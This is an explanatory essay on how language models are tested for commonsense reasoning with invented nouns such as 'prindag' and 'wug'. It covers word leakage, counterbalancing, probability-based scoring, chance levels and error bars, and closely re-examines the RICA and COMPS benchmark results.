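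These findings can be reconciled by looking at the words each study used. Marklová and colleagues used words designed to suggest a meaning, and Gupta and colleagues used extreme cases from a huge pool. The Italian words were more ordinary, and the models inferred little from them. Random assignment should therefore be enough protection for most probes, especially as the premise states the relevant fact outright, so that any faint hint in the sound of "prindag" competes with an explicit statement that the prindag is smaller.

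### When the rest of the sentence reveals the object

An invented noun with no associations doesn't help if the sentence around it identifies the object. For example, a model given the sentence "a blicket is a grey animal with a trunk and tusks" can identify a blicket as an elephant and then use what it learned about elephants in training.

Models can infer what invented words mean from surprisingly little information. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in a text with nonsense and asked language models to translate it back. One model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". None of the nonsense words means "chair", so the model must have relied on grammar and the surrounding text.

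*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how different models represent the same text by measuring how much they agree on which inputs are similar. Agreement was about 0.48 for sentences with one content word replaced, 0.34 for sentences with pseudowords in place of all content words, and 0.31 for plain lists of nonwords. Even nonsense therefore carries some information that these models share, although it may be no more than spelling.

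The risk is greatest for tests that replace the nouns in an existing question, since the model may recognise the original wording. A premise like "a prindag is lighter than a fluberg" fits almost any two objects, so it doesn't reveal what they are. For converted questions, a tester can ask the model to guess the original object and drop the items it guesses correctly. But recognising the original doesn't always lead a model to recall its answer, and the models in MemoReason rarely gave the real document's answer.

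### Unfamiliar words can make a task harder

Leaks make a model look better than it is, but an odd noun can make it look worse. The main evidence comes from Kim and colleagues (2022), who studied COGS, a benchmark in which a model learns to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The training sentences use "hedgehog" only as a subject, and the test sentences use it as an object. This tests generalisation only if the model hasn't already been trained on other text that uses "hedgehog" as an object. T5, a Google model pretrained on a large collection of web pages, almost certainly had been trained on such text.

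Kim and colleagues replaced such words with strings like "bahufowu", after checking that none of the strings occurred in T5's training text. Accuracy fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%, and differed little between short and long strings or between pronounceable and random ones. They concluded that uncontrolled exposure to supposedly novel words had inflated earlier scores.

Another of their results suggests a different explanation for much of this drop, which is that T5 may have found the new strings hard to handle wherever they appeared. When they tested the strings in the same grammatical positions as in training, so that the model didn't have to generalise to a new position, accuracy was only 70% to 78%, compared with 97% for the original words. Accuracy with the same strings in new positions was 74% to 80%.

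In a second version, Kim and colleagues gave each new word its own token with a new vector, so the model could not have seen it before. Accuracy fell to 32% when the vectors were random and to about 6% when they were close to the average of the existing vectors. A smaller T5 with random vectors scored 28% after full pretraining but 75% without pretraining. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirmed the general pattern that replacing the words sharply reduced the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining. The way a tester makes a word new can therefore greatly change the result, even on the same task.

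Later studies took more care when adding new tokens. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) gave the made-up verb "pilked" a random vector, then trained only that vector on an example sentence. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* checked that its made-up vectors resembled those of real tokens without copying any one of them. For Llama 3.2, they were about as far from the centre of the relevant group as real tokens were (1.114 against 1.111), but their similarity to the nearest existing token was 0.23, compared with 0.68 for real words. Adding a token requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't do it with closed models.

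### Searching, swapping and repeating

The first control for spelled-out nouns is to search for them in existing vocabulary, because chance produces real words surprisingly often. Jeong and colleagues combined 15 consonants and 4 vowels into 3,600 four-sound words, but only 3,108 remained after they removed those in pronunciation dictionaries for English, French, Japanese and Korean. Chu and colleagues found 36 real words among the random strings that their classifier had mistaken for words. Gupta and colleagues used a stricter filter that also removed anything that was one letter away from a dictionary word, shared its stem or sounded the same.

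A web search is harder to pass. Marklová and colleagues remark that practically every reasonably short string of letters occurs somewhere on the internet, so they only checked that a sample of their words were rare and didn't already have the intended meaning. This standard is sensible for commonsense probes too, particularly as the training text of most leading models isn't public. Invented nouns also stop being new once they are published. "Prindag" and "fluberg" have been online since 2020, next to the answers to their probes, so anyone running such a test now should generate new nouns.

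The next control is to use two invented nouns in each comparison and have them trade places. If one side were a thimble and the other a prindag, the model might just prefer the familiar word. With two invented nouns, it might still prefer one of them. Suppose that the premise shifts a model's score towards the right answer by *t*, and that the model also favours "wug" over "dax" by *b*. The right answer then leads by

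*t* + *b* when it is about the wug, and *t* − *b* when it is about the dax.

The average is *t*, so the preference cancels. This is called counterbalancing. Misra and colleagues used all 12 ordered pairs of their four nouns.

Counterbalancing works less well if the tester counts right answers instead of averaging the scores. When *b* is larger than *t*, the model gets one order right and the other wrong, which is the score expected from guessing. Counterbalancing still prevents a bias toward "wug" from raising the score above chance, but the bias can hide a weak grasp of the principle.

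The last control is to repeat each probe with several sets of nouns and report how much the results vary. Zhou and colleagues used five sets per statement in some of their training data to give the models more chances to learn the pattern. They also used software to estimate which words BERT relied on most. The list changed with the names in the sentence, so they ran each probe with five different names and kept only the words that ranked in the top five at least three times.

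### Replacing the strings with common names

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether their random strings caused the models' poor scores. They took 4,800 items about social situations, counting each statement three times, and replaced the strings with common first names. The item count is puzzling, because a third of 4,800 is 1,600, the size of the entire handwritten set, and only part of that set is about people. Using names did not significantly change any model's performance, either before or after training on similar statements. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the strings contained no word pieces that helped or distracted the models.

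This is reasonable evidence that the odd strings weren't the main reason these models did poorly. If they had been, scores should have risen with ordinary names, but the models scored close to chance on the handwritten probes with either kind of name. The strings might still lower the scores of a model that could otherwise do the task, as they seem to have done with T5.

The swap can't show how much stored facts about the things in a probe help a model, because a common first name brings hardly any relevant facts. If the premise is that John made the varsity team and Mark didn't, the model has no more information about this John's skill than about a prindag's, so it has to use the premise in both versions. Measuring that help requires familiar objects such as thimbles and elephants.

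## Turning model outputs into scores and setting the chance level

A probe needs a rule for deciding which answer the model gave. Researchers mainly use four methods, and the same model can get a question right under one and wrong under another. Here is how each applies to the probe "A prindag is smaller than a fluberg, so a prindag is ___ likely to fit into a fluberg".

| Method | What the tester compares |
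|---|---|
| Word in a gap | The probabilities of "more" and "less" in the gap |
| Whole sentence | The probabilities of the full sentence with "more" and with "less" |
| Fixed phrase | The probability of "more likely to fit into a fluberg" when the premise has "smaller" and when it has "larger" |
| Written answer | The model's reply and the answer key |

### Two words in a gap

With a masked-word model, the tester calculates

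log P("more" | rest of sentence) − log P("less" | rest of sentence)

and counts the answer as "more" if the result is positive.

The main problem is that a model may favour one word regardless of the premise. Suppose "more" starts out five times as likely as "less". A premise that shifts the odds threefold towards "less" still leaves "more" ahead by 5 to 3, so the answer doesn't change and the premise seems to have had no effect.

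Words outside the pair can also distort the result. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that different wordings of the same idea share a limited amount of probability. One of their examples is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but it is a rare phrase, and much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option. In "a prindag should float ___ than a fluberg", "better" could take probability from "more" in the same way.

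Their correction compares each answer's probability with its probability after a short neutral string, such as "because". For a probe, the tester could use the conclusion without the premise:

log [P(answer | premise and conclusion) / P(answer | conclusion alone)].

In the example above, the odds of "more" are 5 to 3 with the premise and 5 to 1 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 1 to 3, so the corrected answer is "less".

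### Whole sentences

Comparing whole sentences has the same bias towards common words. It also favours shorter answers if the two versions differ in length, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A common remedy is to average the log-probability over the tokens.

The choice of formula can matter a great deal. These are Holtzman and colleagues' scores for the largest GPT-3 model, from 2020, on the same questions:

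| Benchmark | Raw probability | Average per token | Corrected for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction was best or tied for best on most of their datasets at every model size, but it clearly isn't always best.

Masked-word models have no natural way to give a sentence a probability. Testers usually hide each token in turn and add up the results:

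PLL(S) = Σₜ log P(sₜ | all other tokens in S).

This sum, called a pseudo-log-likelihood, is too high for words that the tokenizer splits. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and any one piece is easy to guess from the other two. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) fixes this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word when scoring each piece.

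Tokenizers split most invented nouns, but the resulting inflation of scores should largely cancel when both sentences contain the same nouns. On closely matched pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the fix raised the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa (a later model of the same kind) by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. The fix would matter more if a tester compared sentences with different nouns, such as one about a prindag and one about a thimble.

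### A fixed phrase after two contexts

The simpler COMPS items from Misra and colleagues avoid many of these problems, because the scored phrase never changes. One item compares

log P("can fly" | "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug")

with the same expression for a penguin. The phrase's length and overall frequency affect both sides equally.

Holtzman and colleagues showed the benefit by reversing the questions. In the original version, GPT-3 scored possible endings to "The bar closed because". It gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although both are good explanations. In the reversed version, GPT-3 scored "the bar closed" after each explanation, and the log-probability was about −12 both times.

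However, the fixed-phrase method is easier to pass. Suppose a model gives "more" a probability of 90% when the prindag is smaller and 80% when it is larger. The fixed-phrase method counts this as correct because the premise moved the probability in the right direction. The gap method would mark the second answer wrong because the model would choose "more" in both cases. The fixed-phrase method also can't rule out word association, since "fly" may appear more often near "robin" than near "penguin".

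### Written answers

Outside testers don't have full access to the probabilities of most commercial models, so they have to ask a question and read the reply. This adds a step, because the model has to judge a sentence instead of just continuing it.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting a model with reading its probabilities directly. The direct method might compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", while a prompt would ask which word is most likely to come next. In four experiments with Flan-T5 and GPT-3/3.5 models, the direct method nearly always gave the best scores. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted test isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

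Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and found that those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with direct probabilities, while larger ones did better with prompts. Models were fairly accurate with both methods but often got different items right, with a kappa of only about 0.25 between the two sets of answers. The methods are therefore not interchangeable, even when their average scores are similar.

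*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested whether small Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models infer "the soup is not hot" from "the soup is warm". Direct probabilities mostly gave lower scores than prompts, but the comparison may be biased against direct probabilities because the expected sentence has an extra word, "not", which tends to lower its probability. In the prompts that offered two options, the expected sentence also seems to have always been option 1, so a model that always chose "1" would have scored 100%.

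Song and colleagues control for this by counterbalancing the order of the options. If the sentence of interest comes first in prompt *p*₁ and second in prompt *p*₂, the model's preference for it is

½ [log P("1" | *p*₁) − log P("2" | *p*₁) + log P("2" | *p*₂) − log P("1" | *p*₂)].

Yes/no questions can introduce their own bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) put questions about legal texts to five models, including GPT-4o. When GPT-4o had to choose between two named options in English, it chose the second 1,265 times out of 3,394. When it was asked whether the first option was right for the same questions, it said "no" 2,145 times.

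The results for "Do you disagree...?" cast doubt on Braun's conclusion that models favour "no" whatever it means. Answering "no" to this question meant choosing the first option. GPT-4o had originally chosen that option 2,129 times but said "no" only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than they had originally chosen the first option. A tendency to reject whatever the question proposes fits both results better.

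Some testers score a model using only the probabilities of the permitted answers at the start of its reply. This gives a score even if the model was about to write something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed Qwen3-4B a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as answers. On 118 of 120 items, the most probable first token was a letter answering the multiple-choice question. The permitted numbers had a median total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but rescaling their probabilities would still have produced a normal-looking forecast.

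Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the total probability of the permitted answers, which for a probe would be P("more") + P("less"). They also suggest writing the start of the reply for the model. When they did this with three Qwen3 models, the chance that a forecast ranked a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one rose from 49% to 62% (guessing would give 50%).

If a model writes out its reasoning first, the tester has to find the final answer in the text, and that answer may differ between runs. Averaging *K* replies to each question divides the variance from this randomness by *K*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread and averaging two replies instead of one cuts the total variance of the score by a third. Even unlimited replies would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from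 the choice of questions.

Reasoning also complicates comparisons between models. Brubaker and colleagues read the written answers of one reasoning model but took "yes" and "no" probabilities from the others, and they caution against comparing its results directly with theirs. The reasoning model may have benefited from its training, from the extra steps before its answer, or both.

### What a score of 50% can hide

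Some very different ways of answering a two-way choice score 50%, the same as guessing. The table shows the expected scores on one of RICA's 24-variant principles, where "more" is correct for 12 variants and "less" for the other 12.

| Way of answering | Correct when the answer is "more" | Correct when the answer is "less" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always says "more" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
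| Ignores every "not" but is otherwise right | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores the order of the names but is otherwise right | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Reporting accuracy separately for each answer word reveals whether a model always answers "more". This matters for RICA, which found a strong bias towards positive words. Detecting a model that ignores "not" requires also splitting the results by whether the variant contains "not", because such a model gets every variant without it right and every variant with it wrong. A model that ignores the order of the names but handles everything else correctly does worse than guessing.

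If one answer is correct more often than the other, a model can score above 50% by always giving that answer, so the score to beat is higher. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it is 62.2%. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, the largest GPT-3 model scored 62.5% with raw probabilities, only 0.3 points higher. Hu and Levy avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on items where "yes" is correct and the accuracy on items where "no" is correct. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 50%, whatever the mix of items.

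### Requiring every variant to be right

Zhou and colleagues say that a model understands a principle only if it performs like humans on all of its probes. Read strictly, this means getting every variant right. The chance of guessing all 24 correctly is

(1/2)²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006,

or about 1 in 17 million. A model that always says "more" can't pass at all.

The rule also heavily penalizes good but imperfect readers. If errors are independent, a reader who gets a fraction *a* of the variants right passes *a*²⁴ of the principles.

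| Accuracy on single variants | Principles passed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 91.7% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 97% | 48% |
| 99% | 79% |

A reader with the 91.7% accuracy that people scored on RICA would pass only one principle in eight. If 3% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect model would pass only 48% of the principles.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. A reader who scores 91.7% on single variants could pass almost 92% of the principles if they get every variant of a few principles wrong and the rest right, or none if they make two mistakes on every principle. The human pass rate therefore has to be measured directly, and RICA's human score came from only about 130 sampled statements, too few to do this.

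A slightly looser rule would be more useful. If 22 correct variants out of 24 were enough, someone guessing would still pass only about 2 principles in 100,000, while a reader with 91.7% accuracy and independent errors would pass 68%. Misra and colleagues use a smaller version of the strict rule for some of their results, requiring a model to get all four related comparisons right. A model that guesses would pass 6.25% of the time.

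### How precise a score is

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions the tester could have asked. If they are independent, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 1,600 questions and an accuracy near 50%, this is about 2.5 points, so a score of 52% would be consistent with guessing.

RICA's 1,600 handwritten statements aren't independent, however, because they come from only 80 principles. If a model gets either all or none of a principle's variants right, the test effectively has 80 observations. The margin then grows to about 11 points, or closer to 12 after allowing for the principles with only 8 variants, so a score of 58% could easily be luck.

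The true margin depends on how strongly results for variants of the same principle correlate. With *m* variants per principle and a correlation of *ρ*, the margin grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). RICA has 20 variants per principle on average, so a correlation of 0.2 would give a margin of about 5.4 points.

The correlation can also be negative. A model that always says "more" gets exactly half of each principle's variants right, so it scores 50% whichever principles the tester chooses.

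Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate these correlations from the data. They were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors on one reading-comprehension benchmark, but only 10% larger on another. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, researchers still mostly report scores without error bars.

Testing each probe with five sets of nouns gives five times as many answers but no more principles, so it does little to reduce this uncertainty. Pairing helps more when a tester wants to compare two versions of a test, such as one with thimbles and one with prindags. The variance of the difference is

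Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If the two versions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them item by item halves the variance.

### Scoring simple rules beside the models

Even a precise score well above 50% may not show that a model followed the meaning of the sentences. Some of Brubaker and colleagues' items describe two invented events, as in "Wugfest happened even before Daxday took place", and ask which started first. Counterbalancing the names doesn't stop a model from relying on their position, so the researchers also scored two rules that choose an answer by position alone.

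| Rule | First clause describes the earlier event | First clause describes the later event |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the event named first | 92.5% | 56.4% |
| Pick the event named last | 7.5% | 43.6% |

The columns follow the clauses' grammatical roles, which can differ from their order in the sentence. "Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened" belongs in the right-hand column because "Daxday happened" is grammatically the first clause, even though it appears second.

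The first rule does well in the left-hand column because 10 of the 12 connecting words used there, such as "then" and "afterwards", can't move to the front of the sentence, so the earlier event is nearly always named first. Across both types of item, the rule scores about 73%. A model that scored 70% would therefore be well above the nominal chance level but below this rule, which ignores the connecting word.

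A high score doesn't show that a model uses the rule, since a model that understands every sentence would also do well. Brubaker and colleagues say that finding out which is happening would require examining the models' internal mechanisms. A tester can at least check whether the rule is enough to explain a score by using sentences where the rule fails, such as "Before Daxday took place, Wugfest happened".

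## What the RICA benchmark found in 2021 and since

Zhou and colleagues first posted RICA in May 2020 and last revised it in September 2021. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and ERNIE, a variant of BERT with added information about real-world entities. The models whose sizes the paper lists had 117 to 406 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), which is tiny by current standards.

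Without training on the task, all the models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. After training on machine-generated statements, the best models got almost 90% of new machine-generated statements right, but every model stayed near 50% on handwritten statements. People scored 91.7%.

### Models without training, and people

The untrained models scored between 47.5% and 53.6% on the machine-generated statements and between 49.4% and 50.4% on the handwritten ones. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

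Zhou and colleagues also tried COMET, a version of GPT-2 trained to complete entries from ConceptNet or ATOMIC, the two databases that supplied most of RICA's generated principles. It did no better than ordinary GPT-2. They take this as a sign that storing commonsense knowledge is different from reasoning with it. That may be right, but the database entries are short, so COMET may have struggled with RICA's full sentences.

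In another version of the test, RoBERTa and BART, both trained on a large dataset of such judgements called MNLI, classified whether a conclusion followed from the premise, contradicted it or did neither. They mostly answered "neither" and scored slightly above the chance level of 33%. Their mistake is partly defensible, because many of RICA's principles have exceptions.

The human score comes from 20 people who had not helped write the probes. They answered a 5% sample, and the researchers used the majority answer to each probe. A single person would probably do a little worse. The reported agreement between people (a kappa of 0.768) implies that two people gave the same answer about 88% of the time. If disagreements were spread evenly over the probes, one person would score about 87%. The paper gives one human score for the whole sample, so it's unclear how well people do on the handwritten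 statements alone.

### The preference for "more"

The models were strongly biased towards positive words such as "more", "better" and "easier" over negative words such as "less", "worse" and "harder". Zhou and colleagues report accuracy separately for probes where the positive word is right and probes where the negative word is right. For the negative-word probes, 100% minus the accuracy is the share on which the model wrongly chose the positive word.

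| | Chose the positive word when it was right | Chose the positive word when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-2 | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| RoBERTa-base, trained | 45.8% | 41.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained | 77.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-2, trained | 50.9% | 51.7% |
| People | 90.0% | 6.2% |

If *p* is the figure in the first column and *q* the figure in the second, accuracy on an equal mix of both kinds of probe is

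½ + (*p* − *q*)/2.

The untrained RoBERTa-large scored 51%. It chose the positive word almost nine times in ten whatever the premise said, and that word was correct for half of the probes.

There is little sign that this strong preference hid any real ability. If the premises had been pushing the models toward the right answers, the models should have been more confident when right than when wrong, but they were not. Training also removed almost all of GPT-2's preference, yet its accuracy stayed at about 50%.

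Zhou and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from word frequency. They looked up the words in Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts words in scanned books, and found that the positive ones were about five times as common as their opposites. This explanation is plausible, although "more" has many uses besides comparing two objects. The counts also can't separate the effect of a word being common from that of it being pleasant.

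### Training on generated statements

The researchers then trained the models on three amounts of data. The smallest set had about 1,000 statements that crowd workers had checked. The next had 40,000, made by repeating each of about 8,000 checked statements with five different sets of invented names. The largest had 100,000 statements that nobody had checked.

Each cell below shows accuracy in percent, first on machine-generated statements and then on handwritten ones.

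| Model | Untrained | 1,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 49.2 / 49.4 | 63.1 / 50.2 | 69.9 / 49.7 | 46.1 / 50.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 51.8 / 49.7 | 59.9 / 50.7 | 87.0 / 51.7 | 78.1 / 53.9 |
| ERNIE | 48.0 / 50.3 | 63.1 / 50.2 | 87.7 / 50.0 | 69.3 / 51.0 |
| BART | 47.5 / 50.4 | 60.6 / 49.7 | 69.1 / 49.7 | 50.9 / 50.0 |
| GPT-2 | 51.3 / 49.6 | 50.6 / 49.9 | 66.3 / 49.5 | 32.9 / 49.2 |

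The paper labels ERNIE's smallest training set as 1% of the data and the other models' as 10%, so ERNIE's result in that column may not be comparable to theirs.

RoBERTa-large's 53.9% is the highest score on the handwritten statements in any of the experiments with generated training data. It could easily be luck, since those statements come from only 80 principles.

Some of the improvement on generated statements came without any new principles. BERT-large scored 61.0% after training with one set of names per statement and 85.9% with ten sets. The model may have learned from the extra names that names don't matter. But it also had ten times as many statements to train on, and so took ten times as many training steps per pass through the data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of varied names from the effect of more training.

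The scores in the last column are hard to compare with the rest because the researchers seem to have used a different test set. The paper also gives most models a combined score for the two test sets. For models trained on 40,000 statements, the combined scores are consistent with a mix of 1,000 generated and 1,600 handwritten statements. For models trained on 100,000, they are consistent only with a mix in which about 85% of the statements were generated, which would be the share if the test used all 10,000 checked statements.

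GPT-2 scored 32.9%, far below chance, so it must have learned something that led it to the wrong answer. It may have ignored the order of the names, which would give a score of 33% if it was otherwise right. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break the results down by name order.

### Whether the test principles were new

A high score on the generated statements would mean little if the models had trained on other variants of the same principles. The paper says the 100,000 unchecked statements did not overlap with the test set, but it doesn't say this about the 40,000.

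The counts suggest that the test principles were absent from that set too. The 10,000 checked statements cover about 1,700 principles and the 1,000 test statements cover 170, or roughly six statements per principle in both cases. The researchers therefore seem to have set aside whole principles with all their variants. If they had picked 1,000 statements at random, they would have drawn on almost 800 principles.

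A new principle can still closely resemble one in the training data. For example, one of the generated principles is that a fish is more likely than a horse to be at the bottom of the sea. If the training data included the same principle about a fish and a cow, a model would hardly need to generalise.

The generated statements may also contain a pattern that reveals the answer. Most of the recipes for collecting principles start with a subject, such as priests, and look up a property it has, such as praying, so the entity named first in the original wording has more of that property. The paper prints an example from each of the ten recipes that compare two entities, and the right word is "more" or "better" in all ten.

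If most of the generated principles are like this, a model could pass without using any facts about priests or fish. It could answer "more" for whichever entity the premise names first and "less" for the other, then reverse the answer if the conclusion contains "not".

The same rule would fail on the handwritten statements. The paper prints 20 handwritten principles about materials. Ten have a positive answer, such as glass being more transparent than stone, and ten have a negative one, such as cotton being less sharp than glass. The rule gets half of them right, the same share as the trained models.

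This doesn't prove that the models learned the rule. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how accurate the rule alone would be on the 1,000 test statements, which would show how much of the 87% it could explain. Until someone does, the high scores are weak evidence that the models had learned to apply principles. They do show that the models could learn some regularity in the generated sentences, but it helped almost not at all on the handwritten ones.

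### Training on the handwritten statements

The generated test statements vary only in their negations and the order of the names, while the handwritten ones also use antonyms and paraphrases. A model might therefore fail on the handwritten set because of the wording.

A separate experiment gives some evidence against this. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 80% of the statements from the handwritten principles themselves and tested them on another 10%. Accuracy was still near 50%.

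RICA split its statements in two ways. In one split, the test principles were new to the models. In the other, the models had trained on different statements of the same principles. The models did better on the new principles, even though the second split should have been easier.

The balance of the answers could explain this. If a principle has 12 positive and 12 negative answers, removing a variant with a positive answer from the training data leaves 11 positive and 12 negative. A model that only learned the most common answer for each principle would then get the removed variant wrong.

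The experiment doesn't settle much, because it set aside only eight of the 80 principles for testing and RoBERTa-large seems to have learned very little from the training. The model still chose the positive word about 81% of the time after training on balanced data. A different training method might have worked better.

### Differences between rewordings

Before training, the models preferred positive words. Each type of rewording has equal numbers of positive and negative answers, so this preference made it impossible to tell whether some types were harder than others.

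Once training had reduced the preference, the models' performance differed clearly by type of wording. They did worst on antonyms, such as "contain" in place of "fit into". Negated antonyms, such as "not contain", look more complicated but weren't necessarily harder. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting some pattern in them.

A possible simple explanation for that pattern is that models ignore both the negation and the antonym. They would then get the negated antonym right by accident, because it has the same answer as the original sentence, and get the plain antonym wrong.

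Four of the eight wordings contain an antonym. A model that applied every principle and handled "not" correctly, but treated "contain" as if it meant "fit into", would get those four wrong and the other four right. It would score 50%, the same as expected from random guessing. The average on the handwritten set therefore can't show by itself that a trained model failed to learn the principles.

A better test would use only the 360 handwritten statements whose wording resembles the training data. These cover 60 principles, each written with and without "not" and with the names in three orders. If a model trained on generated statements still scored 50% on these, antonyms and paraphrases could not explain that result. The paper doesn't report a score for these statements alone.

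### The leaderboard and later models

INK Lab's leaderboard for RICA has only five models, all from the original experiments.

| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ERNIE | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| BART | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-2 | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| BERT-large | 49.4% | 49.9% |

The leaderboard's scores for trained models are close to the paper's results on the handwritten set. It omits the scores of almost 90% on generated statements, so training appears to have achieved nothing.

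No one seems to have published RICA results for larger or newer models, so the 2021 scores are not evidence of what the models of 2026 can do. NYU's catalogue *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* lists RICA but notes that the link to its website is dead.

Running RICA on a current model wouldn't settle the question either, because the published statements and answers may be in the model's training data. Changing the nouns would leave the principles and most of the wording the same, so a convincing new run would need new principles as well.

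## Passing known properties to an invented category

In RICA both entities are novel, so a model has only the premise and a general principle to work from. The COMPS benchmark instead connects the invented noun to a familiar one from the model's training data, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." The model has to retrieve the fact that robins can fly and apply it to the wug.

This inference, that a member of a category has the properties of that category, is called property inheritance. Someone who knows only that Luna is a cat will assume that Luna has a tail and can meow. Like most commonsense principles, it is a default with exceptions. Luna could be a Manx, a breed that often has no tail.

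Because COMPS links invented nouns to real categories, a tester can first check whether the model knows that robins fly, and then whether it applies that property to a wug when told that a wug is a robin. This check isn't possible with RICA. COMPS also states the link outright, whereas an earlier test, Leap-of-Thought, left the model to supply it.

### Three steps from robins to wugs

Misra and colleagues, who published the final version of COMPS in 2023, made the items harder in three steps. These are the first two:

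| Step | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | A robin can fly. | A penguin can fly. |
| Invented noun | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. |

COMPS uses the fixed-phrase method, so a model gets an item right if "can fly" is more probable in the correct version. Guessing scores 50% at every step.

The second step prevents a model from succeeding just because it has often read that robins can fly. But a model can still succeed by associating "robin" with "fly", because "robin" appears only in the correct version.

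The third step removes this shortcut by adding a distractor, a true but irrelevant sentence. This step has two versions, which differ in the order of the premises. The word "therefore" introduces each conclusion.

| Version | Premises | Correct conclusion | Incorrect conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier distractor | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. | A wug can fly. | A dax can fly. |
| Distractor in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. | A wug can fly. | A dax can fly. |

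Both conclusions now follow the same two premises and differ only in the invented noun, so the score is

log P("can fly" | both premises, "Therefore, a wug") − log P("can fly" | both premises, "Therefore, a dax").

An association between "robin" and "fly" raises both terms, so a model has to track which invented noun goes with which animal to do reliably better than chance.

### Choosing wrong animals that resemble the right one

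The known properties come from a survey in which 123 people listed properties of 638 everyday things. People tend to leave out what is obvious. They listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, so if the raw lists had been the answer key, a model would have been scored wrong for saying that most other animals breathe. Misra and colleagues used a version with 521 concepts and 3,645 properties, in which researchers had filled such gaps by hand.

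Each correct concept needs an incorrect partner that lacks the property. If the partner is too different, the item is easy: a model needs very little knowledge to prefer "a lion is a mammal" to "tea is a mammal". For each pair of a concept and a property, the researchers therefore chose the most similar concept without the property, using three measures of similarity, and added a random one for comparison. These are the partners for a zebra when the property is having stripes:

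| Basis for the choice | Partner | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a hierarchy of categories | Horse | 0.88 |
| Shared properties | Deer | 0.63 |
| Words that appear in similar contexts | Giraffe | 0.75 |
| Random | Bat | – |

The second measure is the number of properties that two concepts share divided by the number that at least one of them has. The value of 0.63 for zebras and deer means that they share 63% of their combined properties. The three measures use different scales, so the table doesn't show that a horse is more like a zebra than a deer is.

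Similar partners made the first step much harder, lowering accuracy by as much as 25 percentage points. GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, scored highest with similar partners, at 76%, while the lowest score with random partners was 71%. GPT-J chose the right concept against all four partners only 53% of the time (chance was 6.25%). If COMPS had used only random partners, it would have made the models' knowledge look much more precise than it was.

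### What the distractors did

Misra and colleagues tested 22 models from 2018 to 2021, with 11 million to 6 billion parameters. They used only animals for the items with invented nouns. The average scores were:

- 67.1% on known animals
- 68.9% with an invented noun
- 59.2% with an earlier distractor
- 47.2% with a distractor in between.

Adding the invented noun alone did no harm. With a distractor in between, the average was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

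A model that always attached the property to the noun it read last would get every item with an earlier distractor right and every item with a distractor in between wrong, for an average of 50%. The two actual scores average 53.2%, so most of the apparent success with earlier distractors could come from a preference for the more recent noun.

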